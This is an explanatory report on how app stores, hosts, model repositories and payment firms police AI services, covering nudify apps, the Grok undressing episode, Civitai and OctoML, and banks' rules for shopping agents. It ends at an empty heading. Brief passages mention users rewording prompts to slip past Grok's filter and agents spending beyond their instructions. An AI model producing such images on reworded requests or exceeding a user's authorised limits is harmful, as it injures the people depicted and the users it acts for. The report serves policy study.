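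Reviewers can more easily enforce a rule about what appears on the screen. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer site, a developer said Apple had repeatedly rejected an app under the data rule. Apple's reviewers objected that the app appeared to send personal data to an outside AI service without explaining what it sent, naming the recipient and asking permission. But reviewers can't tell from a proper permission notice what the model will draw. For *Dangerous by Design*, published in April 2026, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project tested an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat. The app displayed a notice that xAI, which develops Grok, might process uploaded images, and then produced a topless picture of the woman in the test photo.

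Age ratings depend even more on the developer. Apple generates them from the developer's answers to a questionnaire, according to its *Age ratings values and definitions*. 9to5Mac reported that Apple had added new questions and would block updates from anyone who had not answered them by 31 January 2026. Developers also had to consider AI assistants and chatbots when estimating how often sensitive content appears. Google told the Tech Transparency Project that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets the ratings on its store.

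The April audit found 31 nudify apps rated as suitable for minors. One of them, FaceTool, could put a clothed woman's face on a topless body and was rated for all ages on Google Play. Masaki Matsushita, the Tokyo developer of Uncensored AI, had rated it 16+ and told the auditors, "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content." The app's name gives some reason to doubt this. Still, a developer who rents a model from another company may not know its limits, so even honest answers to a rating questionnaire can be wrong.

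### Grok and the threat of removal

In the first days of January 2026, many X users replied to women's photos by asking Grok to undress the women. ISD found more than 428,000 posts between November 2025 and 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance, most of them from the end of December to 11 January. The count covers requests, not the pictures Grok produced.

By 9 January three Democratic senators had written to Apple and Google. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, describes their demand that the companies remove X and Grok from their stores until Elon Musk, who controls both apps, dealt with the problem. They asked for an answer by 23 January, according to MacRumors' *U.S. Senators Ask Apple and Google to Remove X and Grok Apps* (2026). Apple and Google have defended their control over distribution,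 in public and in court, by arguing that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators wrote that leaving Grok up would undermine that argument, especially after both companies had responded to government pressure by quickly removing apps for reporting immigration enforcement.

Apple did not comment publicly. It answered the senators on 30 January, and the public learned what it had done only in April, when NBC News obtained the letter. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* gives the sequence:

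1. Apple found that both X and Grok violated its guidelines, and demanded a plan for moderating content.
2. xAI submitted an update, which Apple rejected because the "changes didn't go far enough".
3. Apple reviewed revised versions of both apps and decided that X had substantially resolved its violations but Grok had not.
4. Apple rejected the Grok version and warned that it could remove the app.
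5. After further exchanges, Apple approved a later version of Grok as substantially improved.

Rejecting an update is a less visible sanction than removing the app. The existing version normally stays in the store, but the developer cannot release new features or bug fixes until Apple approves an update. In a case like this, the version that prompted the complaint therefore remains available while Apple reviews its replacement.

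MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* credits Apple with instigating xAI's changes to Grok, which is more than the evidence supports. Apple's letter to senators is good evidence that it applied pressure, but much weaker evidence that the pressure was decisive. X's restriction to paying users dates from 9 January and its safeguards against undressing from 14 January, but news reports of the letter don't date Apple's rejections, so it is hard to match any change to a demand. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California also opened investigations that month, and Indonesia blocked Grok. In the letter, Apple was describing its own conduct to senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

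The fix was only partial. NBC News found in April that Grok could still generate similar images, apparently because some users had reworded their requests. The Tech Transparency Project found that the iPhone and Android versions of Grok refused to undress women in uploaded photos, and it left Grok out of its count of nudify apps. Both findings could be right if the filter blocked direct requests but missed some reworded ones. But while Apple was negotiating over the Grok app, another app, Uncensored AI, was using xAI's Grok technology to undress people.

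Google has not disclosed what action it took over Grok, if any. X and Grok were both still on Google Play in late January. The later improvement in the Android app doesn't show that Google acted, because xAI could have changed Grok for every platform at once to satisfy Apple or a regulator.

In June 2026 Apple made much of its private practice a written rule. The new text of guideline 1.2, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), requires developers to remove prohibited content themselves. If Apple finds some, it will ask the developer to remove it and provide a plan to improve compliance, and it may take the app down until the developer can demonstrate improvement. "Egregious or repeated behavior" can lead to immediate removal and expulsion from Apple's developer programme, which would affect all of the developer's apps.

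### What the audits found

While Apple was negotiating with xAI, the Tech Transparency Project was looking for lesser-known apps with the same capability. For its report *Broken Promises*, published on 27 January 2026, staff searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and added apps from a list that the broadcaster CNBC had shared. They uploaded photos of AI-generated women and asked each app to undress the woman or put her face on a nude body. They used only free features, and if an app had none, they looked at the templates on its home screen.

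The April audit measured what the stores showed new customers. The auditors created fresh accounts and entered seven search terms, including "deepfake", "face swap" and "adult AI". They recorded the suggestions that appeared after each keystroke and tested the top ten results for each term, including advertisements. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown then tested face-swap apps by hand for a working paper that Indicator covered.

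| Audit | Apps examined | Apps that could undress someone | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Transparency Project, January 2026 | Search results and CNBC's list | 55 on Google Play, 47 on Apple's store | 31 by Google; 28 by Apple's count, 27 by the auditors' |
| Tech Transparency Project, April 2026 | 49 on Google Play, 46 on Apple's store | 20 on Google Play, 18 on Apple's store | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
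| Cornell and Georgetown, reported by Indicator, June 2026 | 155 face-swap apps | 109, plus 16 that refused some attempts | 43 by the two companies together |

The 102 listings the auditors counted in January were 64 different apps, because 38 were in both stores. The auditors also used a broad standard that counted apps that would put a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Google's rules prohibit sexually suggestive poses in which the subject is "minimally clothed", but developers dispute that this covers swimwear. Kindroid, a companion chatbot, refused to send a topless picture based on an uploaded photo but agreed to send one in a bikini. Its developer said this showed the filter working as designed. A lawyer for the face-swap app Reface said Google had investigated the app after the January report and found it fully compliant.

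The analytics firm AppMagic estimated that the apps in the January audit had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue over their lifetimes. These figures don't measure abuse, because most of the apps swap faces, animate portraits or edit photos, and the totals include everyone who installed them for those purposes. AI Dress Up, an app for trying on clothes, had more than 10 million downloads and could produce a topless image if the user asked for one and tapped through a warning. Bodiva, which had a template called "Show Off Body" that undressed the subject with one tap, had a little over 10,000 downloads. Their combined total mostly reflects the popularity of AI Dress Up. Measuring abuse would require data on what people typed and uploaded, which AppMagic doesn't have, though the developers may.

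Downloads did not fall between the audits either. The total for the April apps was only 483 million, but the auditors had chosen those apps differently. The April apps had earned $122 million, slightly more than the January figure.

The most damaging finding for the stores in April was that their own search and advertising promoted these apps, because a store controls both even when it has misjudged an app. In three of the seven Apple searches, the top result was an advertisement for an app that could undress someone. Typing "AI NS" brought up the suggestion "image to video ai nsfw", which led to several more. Google's store showed a carousel of sponsored apps for "adult AI" and "AI NSFW". One of them, Magic AI, had a template labelled "AI remove clothes" and another described as turning a portrait into a scene of "forced sex".

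An app store can also disadvantage an AI app without rejecting it, by giving it less prominent placement. In August 2025, Musk accused Apple of favouring OpenAI and asked why it had left Grok out of its "Must Have" selection, according to Fortune (2025). At the time, ChatGPT ranked first among free iPhone apps in the United States and Grok ranked sixth. Musk's complaint does not by itself show that Apple disadvantaged Grok.

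ISD's searches suggest that the stores later fixed at least part of the problem. In March 2026, ISD could easily find nudify apps in both stores with common search terms. By June, the same terms no longer turned them up, and ISD concluded that both companies had acted. In between, the Tech Transparency Project had published its second audit, and a coalition of campaign groups had asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the stores, according to EPIC (2026), a coalition member. Clean search results make it harder for a curious teenager to find such an app, but they don't prove that the apps are gone. Indicator's report on the 109 face-swap apps also appeared in June, and an app marketed as a way to make friends laugh may not appear in a search for "nudify".

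### Commission or difficulty?

Apple and Google take up to 30 percent of in-app purchases and also sell the advertisements. The Tech Transparency Project suggests that this income may explain why they have been less than vigilant. Based on the January figures, the two companies could have earned at most about $35 million in commission over the apps' lifetimes, including income from harmless use. Each has annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It is hard to believe that either would knowingly risk a scandal, or its legal argument about safety, for a share of that commission.

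Their behaviour after each report also suggests that they had not deliberately chosen to keep the money. Google removed 31 apps within hours of telling CNBC that it had suspended several. Apple removed 28 and warned other developers that it would remove their apps too if they did not fix them. If commission had been the main motive, Google might also have become stricter than Apple after October 2025, when a court injunction led it to stop requiring American apps to use its billing system. Google's *We’re updating our Policies in the US* (2025) announced the change. Six months later, the auditors found nearly the same share of nudify apps in the two stores' results, 41 percent on Google's and 39 percent on Apple's. This is a weak test, since developers could still choose Google's billing and the company still sold advertisements.

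The other explanation is that general-purpose editors are hard to judge. A face-swap app works the same way on a film poster and on a pornographic photo, and the harm comes from what the user supplies. Some developers seemed surprised. Bizo Mobile, the Polish company that makes AI Dress Up, agreed that the app should not undress people and released a stronger filter for Android the same day, though its iPhone version needed more work.

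Yet the auditors detected most of these failures with one uploaded photo and a one-sentence prompt, and a store could do the same. It is harder to decide whether a bikini image counts as a failure, how many refusals make a filter adequate, and when to test again. Retesting matters because filters change. DreamFace, RemakeFace and Collart all produced nudity in January. By the second audit they refused to, but still made bikini pictures. Warnings and publicity can evidently improve an app that stays in the store, but a later update could undo the improvement.

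None of this explains an advertisement for an app with a template called "AI remove clothes", unless the developer added the template after the store had checked the app. A lack of incentive to look seems a better explanation for both the advertisements and the face-swap apps. Each app that a store fails to test earns it a little money and causes it no problems until an outsider finds the app. In an earlier case, Apple removed three AI nude apps only after 404 Media sent it links to them, which the reporters took as a sign that Apple could not find the apps itself. Google (2024) told developers in June 2024 that it would reject or remove AI apps without proper safeguards, but in 2026 its largest known removals of nudify apps still followed lists supplied by journalists and campaigners.

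### Apps that write other apps

Apple's powers over AI extend well beyond sexual content. "Vibe coding" apps let a user describe a program in ordinary language and have a model write it. MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines* page carries a report that Apple had quietly blocked updates for popular vibe coding apps. The obvious obstacle for these apps is guideline 2.5.2, under which an app may not "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features". Apple wrote the rule so that an app would stay as its reviewers had approved it. An app that builds and runs new programs on request will conflict with the rule even if every program is harmless.

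Apple allows two exceptions that might help. Educational apps may download code in limited circumstances if the user can see and edit all of it. Guideline 4.7 permits small web-based programs inside an app, but the developer must provide an index that links to each one. A shop with a fixed catalogue of games can do that, but a service whose customers create new programs every minute would have to keep adding to the index and would be responsible for the compliance of software its staff had never seen.

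Apple approved face-swap apps whose output it could not foresee, but blocked updates to coding apps, apparently for much the same reason, that it could not foresee what they would produce. One difference is that guideline 2.5.2 prohibits a technique, which a reviewer can recognise without guessing how customers will use the app.

### Websites, direct installation and other stores

Apple directs developers who dislike its rules to the open web, which iPhone users can reach through its Safari browser. The web is a very good alternative for nudify services. ISD identified 181 websites that would undress or sexualise an uploaded photo, and together they had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. The ten largest received 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. More than half of those visits came from people who went directly to the site's address, and a quarter came from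 unpaid search results. None of these sites needed an app store's approval. A coding service can likewise run its programs in a browser and avoid guideline 2.5.2.

Telegram is a harder case because the nudify bots run inside an app that both stores carry. Apple or Google could threaten to remove Telegram, as Apple did with Grok, but removal would cut off an entire messaging service to target a small part of its activity.

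Developers can increasingly reach phones without the main app store, in large part because of competition law. In April 2026 Apple's guidelines allowed other app marketplaces in the European Union and Japan, and direct downloads from developers' websites in the EU. By June Apple had replaced the place names with "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms.

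Apple still reviews iPhone apps that take these routes, through a process called notarisation, but it applies only some of its guidelines. In the April text, these included the rules on sharing data with AI companies, downloading code and answering the age questionnaire, but not the ban on pornographic material or the general duty to moderate users' content. Apple would therefore check whether an image generator distributed outside its store asked permission before sending a photo to xAI, but would not apply its pornography ban to the image xAI returned.

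Android has long allowed people to install apps from outside Google's store, but Google has begun to require developers to identify themselves. From 30 September 2026, Google requires a verified developer to register any app from participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand before it can be installed on a certified Android device. Registration identifies an app's publisher and does not assess what images its model can generate. It could still make it harder for a developer Google has expelled to return under another name.

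## How web hosts, cloud providers and model repositories withdraw service

A nudify service on the open web avoids Apple's and Google's reviewers, but it still needs a server, a domain name and a computer that can run its model. The companies that sell these rarely check the product first. A host or domain seller usually starts service within minutes of taking a customer's card details, so it tends to learn what a site does only when somebody complains. Its options then depend on which part of the site it handles.

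### What each supplier can see and stop

When someone visits a nudify site to upload a classmate's photo, the browser first looks up the site's domain name, which the operator bought from a registrar. The registrar knows who paid for the name, or at least who claims to have, but never handles the photo. It can suspend the name, which makes the site unreachable at that address. The site's files stay where they were, and the operator can point a new name at them the same day.

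The photo then travels to the site, often through a content delivery network, which keeps copies of the site's public pages on machines close to its visitors and blocks hostile traffic. The network normally has to decrypt the traffic to do this, so it could inspect the photo, but it would soon lose its other customers if it routinely read uploads. The web host stores the site's files and its database of users, and can delete both.

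An AI service often runs its model on another company's machines. A cloud provider that rents out graphics chips by the hour can see how busy the chips are and what the customer owes, but a nudify service and an editor for clothing catalogues look similar on both measures. Customer checks on very large computing orders would miss both services, because neither needs much computing. An inference provider sells the model's output instead of machine time. It receives each request, runs the model and returns the picture, so it can detect abuse as it happens and block a single request without closing the account.

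Google learns far less from its sign-in button, which shows it only which account logged in to which site. If Google disables the button, visitors have to register another way, such as with an email address. An operator needs to download a model only once, so the model repository's role has usually ended long before a visitor arrives.

### Hosts and content delivery networks

Cloudflare has argued for years that a content delivery network bears less responsibility for a website than the site's host does, because a host can remove the material from its machines, while material dropped by Cloudflare stays online at the host. Cloudflare also compares itself to a fire brigade, which puts out house fires regardless of the owner's character. It applies stricter content rules to sites it hosts than to sites it only protects, and it generally passes complaints about protected sites on to their hosts.

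The EU's Digital Services Act draws a similar line. A host can become liable if it knows about illegal material and leaves it up. A service that only makes temporary copies mainly has to remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered the original removed.

This reasoning works best for one bad page on a large site, because the host can delete that page while the network can only stop serving the whole site. A nudify service has no legitimate content to protect. The network also makes the host harder to find. Anyone who looks up a protected site's IP address finds Cloudflare's instead, so a woman whose photo is on the site depends on Cloudflare to identify the host or to forward her complaint, which doesn't help if the host ignores it.

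There is also some tension in Cloudflare's argument. If its departure would change little, it has little reason to keep serving a site devoted to abuse. But a widely hated site may depend on Cloudflare's protection to stay online, in which case the company's decision matters much more than the comparison with a host suggests. Cloudflare has made exceptions to its general policy, dropping the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer in 2017 and the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in 2022, the latter within days of publishing a defence of that policy. Its harder problem is explaining why a nudify site should not be another exception.

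### Who serves the nudify sites

A July 2025 Indicator audit led by Lakatos, an investigative researcher, found that 62 of 85 nudify sites used Amazon or Cloudflare and 53 used Google sign-in. Inspecting source code can identify these services because a page's publicly readable code includes the addresses of the scripts and images the browser must fetch, such as those for a Google login button or a file on an Amazon server. But the code of a site behind Cloudflare may not show which company stores its files, so the audit could have missed some sites' hosts, including Amazon.

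For the audit, Lakatos and Indicator also estimated the industry's revenue by studying the sites' business models and data from several outside platforms. According to SpaceDaily, they estimated that 18 of the sites made between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in the six months to May 2025, and that the 85 together may be worth up to $36 million a year. The annual figure looks like double the top of the range for 18 sites, which is $36.8 million. Doubling the bottom gives $5.2 million. Outsiders can see a site's prices and estimate its traffic, but they have to guess how many visitors pay, and that guess could easily account for a sevenfold range. At $10 for a bundle of credits, a common price, the six-month estimate would mean between 260,000 and 1.84 million purchases.

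Cloudflare and Google were still supplying nudify sites at the end of the year. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) used data from BuiltWith, a service that catalogues the technology behind websites, and found Cloudflare on five of ten leading nudify sites and Google login on six. Those ten were among the most popular sites, so comparing them with the earlier 85 can't show whether either company had reduced its service to such sites.

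Indicator, which has a staff of two, wrote in *Exposing the scourge of AI nudifiers* that no company had ever disputed its findings on nudify services, and that companies typically moved quickly to remove the ads, apps and other content it reported. As with the app stores, the removals came after outsiders supplied lists.

In March 2026 ISD collected domain registrations, network addresses, security certificates and server responses for its larger sample of 181 sites. Cloudflare relayed traffic to 104 of them, and Vercel, which hosts the part of a web application that visitors see, served 28. Namecheap was the registrar for 65. Cloudflare was also the registrar for about 12 percent of the domains. In that role, it can't refer complaints to a host on the ground that it only speeds up traffic.

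ISD concludes that action by Cloudflare, Namecheap or Google could disrupt a disproportionate share of these sites. That is plausible for Cloudflare and Namecheap, but ISD probably overestimates Google's influence. Google's Tag Manager appeared on 93 sites, but it mainly helps operators measure visitors and advertising, and a site can run without it. Google Trust Services had issued security certificates, which let browsers encrypt their connection to a site, for 58 percent of the sample. Cloudflare's share was also 58 percent, and the two figures probably describe many of the same sites, because Cloudflare automatically obtains certificates for its customers, often from Google. If Google refused to issue them, most of these sites would switch to another free issuer.

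ISD then examined 28 high-traffic sites more closely to work out who ran them. It computed a short fingerprint of each site's favicon, the small icon in a browser tab, and looked for other domains with the same fingerprint. This method alone produced at least 12 groups of domains that seemed to share an operator. ISD found further links through network addresses, support emails and terms of service that named the same company.

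These clues vary in strength. Two sites that publish the same support email very probably have the same owner. Ten domains shared one IP address at Vercel, but Vercel serves many unrelated customers from a single address, so that match needs other evidence. Old copies of a site can also help identify its owner. Bellingcat's *Behind a Secretive Global Network of Non-Consensual Deepfake Pornography* (2024) reports that cached versions of at least three Clothoff sites listed Itai Tech as their owner, a company that had seemed to be linked only to nudify sites under other names.

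The clusters give suppliers a reason to act against the customer and not just the domain. A registrar that checks which other names share an account or a payment card could close several sites together. Privacy services hid the owner's details in the public record of 144 of the 181 domains, but a registrar can usually see more than the public. The operators have prepared for such action. One of the busiest services had companies registered in England and Belize and chose Estonian law for its terms. It used separate companies to collect the money and provide the service, so a host that drops one may soon receive an application from the other.

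### OctoML and Civitai, December 2023

Civitai lost a computing supplier about 18 months before it lost its card processor. When someone used Civitai's image generator, Civitai passed the request to OctoML, an inference provider, which ran the model on Amazon's servers. OctoML's executives knew what some customers were making. They had acknowledged that the company was generating images for Civitai that "could be categorized as child pornography", and their internal chat messages leaked to reporters. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes what followed:

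1. On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published its investigation. The same day, Civitai began to block requests that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. It also began to modify every request with a detected mature theme, to steer the model away from depicting children.
2. Within days, OctoML put its own filter on everything it generated for Civitai. A request for "woman nude" now returned an error message with OctoML's name in it.
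3. OctoML ended the contract and told 404 Media that the decision reflected its commitment to safe and responsible use of AI.
4. Civitai gave its users a link to OctoML's contact form so that they could complain, and looked for a supplier "who believes in the open source way".
5. On Saturday, 9 December, Civitai announced that it had found a possible replacement and that sexual images might return the next day.

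OctoML already knew about the images when the public learned of them on 5 December. It could have stopped the misconduct earlier but did so only after a news report, which is a plain example of Kraakman's problem of weak private incentives. Amazon's machines had produced the same images, but its customer was OctoML, and 404 Media reported no action by Amazon.

A Civitai community manager called OctoML's filter very conservative and expected it to block harmless pictures. Civitai's own measures were more precise but left gaps. By that first evening, Civitai had applied its safeguard against depicting children to more than 1.4 million images. Its celebrity block stopped requests for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but let through sexual images of other stars.

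### The closure of MrDeepFakes, May 2025

The shutdown of MrDeepFakes is harder to reconstruct because nobody outside the site knows which supplier withdrew service. NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025) cites academic research that found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on the site in November 2023. The videos depicted 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. The site paid video creators in cryptocurrency, according to The Logic's *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*, so a card network would have had limited influence over those payments.

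In January 2025, Der Spiegel said it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old who worked at a Toronto hospital. Journalists from Bellingcat, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and two Danish news organisations later approached a hospital pharmacist in Ontario for comment. At the end of April, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act. On 5 May, the site's videos were replaced by a notice about the lost service provider and lost data. The operators added that they would not relaunch and that any site claiming otherwise was fake. Two days later, the journalists named the pharmacist.

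404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* could not establish which service had cut off the site, or why. Bellingcat (2025) thought the timing made a connection with its own investigation likely. The two accounts are compatible, since a supplier might have left because it heard about the reporters, or the operator might have decided to quit and used a supplier as an excuse.

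If the notice was accurate about the data loss, the missing provider was most likely a host or storage company, because registrars, sign-in services and payment companies do not hold a site's videos. At an assumed 200 megabytes each, the 43,000 videos would take up 8.6 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive in 2025, so the operator could have kept a copy at home. The closure is therefore decent evidence that a host can end a badly prepared site, but poor evidence that it could end one whose operator was determined to keep it running.

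### What repositories hosted before the 2025 bans

A model repository's moderators have to judge an upload before any harm becomes visible. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined what Civitai and Hugging Face had accepted by the end of 2024. It found 34,439 models on Civitai tagged "Celebrity", with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Four-fifths were also tagged "LoRA". Some of the subjects were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

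Researchers labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using each model's name and description. About 2,080 were meant to reproduce an identifiable person, and 96 percent of those people were women. Civitai held 1,884 of these models and Hugging Face 197. Uploads jumped around the time Flux was released in August 2024, and by December 44 percent of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai depicted real people.

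For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models, so they inferred sexual intent from the text accompanying each file. Among the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy", 77 models had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". None of these figures is a good estimate of how many people used the models for pornography. "Sexy" could describe an ordinary glamour portrait, and Civitai's ban on sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid more explicit tags.

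At the time, Civitai prohibited depictions of real people in any "mature or suggestive context", but it applied this rule to the sample pictures on a model's page and not to what the model could produce. Hugging Face's rule was stricter and prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it. However, Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent on any page they examined, and inferred that Hugging Face mostly waited for reports.

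Money does not explain many of the uploads, since Civitai users had tipped the makers of these 34,439 models about $1,500 in total, or roughly four cents a model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted a single model each, so the other half accounted for 96 percent of the collection, and one user had posted 975. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning prolific offenders as well as deleting their files. They also propose that repositories require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a person, similar to Mastercard's approach to adult films.

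### Why a moderator cannot read a file's purpose

A moderator cannot tell from a LoRA's weights whose face it produces or what someone will do with it. The moderator can load the file and generate test pictures to see the face. Civitai could afford this because it already sells image generation and uploads of "Celebrity" models peaked at almost 2,400 in December 2024, or fewer than 80 a day. But the test works only if the moderator recognises the face. A film star is easy to recognise, but a moderator has no way to tell an uploader's former girlfriend from an invented woman.

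Repositories enforce bans better when they can recognise prohibited content without identifying the person depicted. Civitai bans photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to make them. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material. That count excludes any uploads that got through, but the contrast with 34,439 celebrity models suggests that Civitai's choice of rules mattered at least as much as its technical ability to enforce them.

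A repository that warns users before taking down files also gives them time to make copies. When Civitai announced its ban on models of real people in May 2025, it gave the original uploaders a short period before removal. By then, users were already organising an archive on the chat service Discord, as 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports, and the announcement sped them up. Civitai could in principle have given Hugging Face digital fingerprints of the banned files so that Hugging Face could reject exact copies. Altering a few numbers in a file would have defeated this check, though many people might not have bothered.

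Hugging Face also lets publishers put a model behind a gate. Users must then log in, share their contact details and agree to the publisher's terms, and the publisher can approve requests by hand or have the site approve them all automatically. The gate records who took a copy and gives the publisher a chance to refuse, so it is a sensible tool for a laboratory that wants to know who is using its model. It does very little to limit the spread of a LoRA trained on images of an actress, because the uploader decides whether to add a gate and wants people to download the file.

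### Hugging Face, Civitai and GitHub compared

GitHub has had the same trouble for longer, although it mainly stores code, which is somewhat easier to interpret than a file of model weights. Ding and colleagues list several early tools it hosted, including DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, and DeepFaceLab, a popular face-swap program. GitHub removed copies of DeepNude's code that year. It later added a policy on synthetic media that prohibits projects designed or promoted for making NCII but allows general-purpose tools.

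| Repository | Rule on real people | What a moderator has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (wording quoted in 2025) | People depicted must have given explicit consent; sexual content made without it is banned | Whether the person agreed |
| Civitai (since May 2025) | No models based on real people, sexual or not | Whether the person exists |
| GitHub | Face-swap code may stay; projects designed or promoted for NCII may not | What the project is for |

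Civitai's rule is now the easiest to apply, but it also blocks everyone with a harmless reason to make a likeness. Hugging Face's rule comes closest to addressing the actual wrong, the lack of consent, but moderators can't tell from a file whether the person consented, and uploaders have little reason to disclose that consent is missing. If Hugging Face required proof of consent at upload, as Hawkins and colleagues recommend, the rule would be much easier to enforce, and most models of famous people would presumably fail it.

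GitHub's rule depends heavily on how developers describe their work. DeepFaceLab's GitHub page used to link to MrDeepFakes for technical help, which left little doubt about one of the program's main uses. A developer could have deleted that link to satisfy a moderator without changing the code.

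## How payment and network firms set terms for AI agents and crawlers

Card networks, banks and Cloudflare also set rules for AI systems that make purchases or visit websites. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a task, such as buying shoes, without the user directing each step. A crawler copies web pages in bulk to build a search index or train a model. A bank or website can refuse either one, whether or not it has produced objectionable images.

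### How an agent pays

A user who asks an agent to find running shoes and spend up to $120 on them first has to authorise the purchase. On 17 September 2026, Mastercard began letting cardholders give an agent a virtual card that it can use without checking in each time. According to *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026), the cardholder can cap the spending, restrict the agent to certain shops or insist on approving each purchase. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa had promised similar limits for purchases through ChatGPT. Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September, presents each purchase to the user for final approval.

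To pay, the agent can type in the customer's ordinary card number, as a person would, which requires no cooperation from the bank. It can also use a token, a substitute card number that the network can cancel without replacing the card. *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mastercard wants agents to use tokens for whichever card the customer prefers, so that the customer keeps that card's rewards. A third option is a single-use card. Muse can pay through Link, Stripe's digital wallet, which more than a million businesses accept directly. For any other shop, Stripe issues Muse a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

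At checkout, the shop decides whether to accept an automated customer. If it does, the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment. According to Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a business that issues its own cards for agents can add fraud checks at this stage and set permissions for each card.

It is much less clear who bears the loss if the agent spends $210 or buys the wrong shoes. American law protects cardholders against unauthorised charges, but someone who hands a card to an agent has authorised it to buy something. Mastercard keeps a record, called Verifiable Intent, of who authorised the agent and what it was allowed to buy. This should settle the $210 case by showing the $120 limit. It helps less if the agent spends $110 on a pair the cardholder dislikes, since the agent was arguably entitled to choose it. Mastercard told Sataua that cardholders would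 keep their usual protections, but did not say who would pay if an agent exceeded its instructions.

Visa plans to handle disputes over AI agents' transactions under essentially the same rules as any other. In April, Kubinec (2026) reported in *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* that American Express had gone further and pledged to cover the cost of agents' errors. American Express is usually both the network and the cardholder's bank, so it can make that promise with its own money. To make the same promise, Mastercard would have to commit the money of the banks that issue its cards.

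### What a developer has to do to be accepted

An agent can pay by typing in card numbers without anyone's permission until a bank starts refusing it. Official routes begin by identifying the agent. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes a developer kit that includes a registration service for agents. The company reserves its authentication tools for agents it has verified, and it lets cardholders control what an agent may spend and what it is supposed to buy.

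Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the other networks to take on a similar role. In a research note quoted in American Banker's *Mastercard accelerates AI shopping ahead of the holidays*, they wrote that networks could build trust by registering agents, setting liability rules and defining what counts as a valid purchase by an agent. Jefferies presented this as a commercial opportunity, but these functions also make up most of a licensing system.

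By 17 September 2026, both Visa and Mastercard had released products for managing the risks of agents. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that they were also working on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol with Ant International, a payments company based in Singapore. The name comes from "know your customer", the checks a bank makes on a person's identity before opening an account. An equivalent check for an agent would establish which company runs it, whom it is acting for and what that person has allowed. A shared protocol could save a developer from proving this separately to each payment company, but an agent that failed the check could lose access to all of them.

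Meta is developing its own standard, called Poppy, with the customer-service company Sierra. It covers how a personal agent identifies itself, obtains the customer's permission and deals with a business, for tasks such as buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Like the card networks' schemes, it would help a business establish who is responsible for an agent. Establishing responsibility does not show whether the underlying model can resist a fraudulent website, and even a registered, legitimate agent might fail to do so.

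### JPMorgan's block

On 13 November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking AI agents from shopping with credit card numbers its customers had given them (summarised in PYMNTS, *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards*, 2026). Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, so the block was JPMorgan's own policy, not a Visa or Mastercard rule.

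Agents could still complete purchases with Stripe's one-time virtual card. Merchants complained that it counts as a commercial card and costs them more to accept. If the fee were, hypothetically, one percentage point higher, a shop would pay an extra $3 on a $300 sale, even though the customer chose to use an agent and the bank chose to refuse the card number.

JPMorgan had explained a similar block a month earlier, when it stopped outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) quotes the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, who told investors on 13 October that letting in just any agent was "too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". A spokesperson said the bank refuses agents that use customers' banking credentials but supports data sharing through open banking providers. In open banking, the customer authorises the bank to pass information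 to another company, which does not need the customer's password. Muse uses such a provider, Plaid, to show people their balances and investments.

Other banks set a similar limit. Within a week, four of the largest American banks had decided to let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

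The objection to agents using a customer's password or card number has a sound technical basis. The bank can mistake such an agent for the customer, or for a thief who has stolen the customer's details. It may not know which company runs the agent, and it can't easily cut off that agent alone. Tokens and open banking connections address both problems.

### Cloudflare's rules for crawlers and agents

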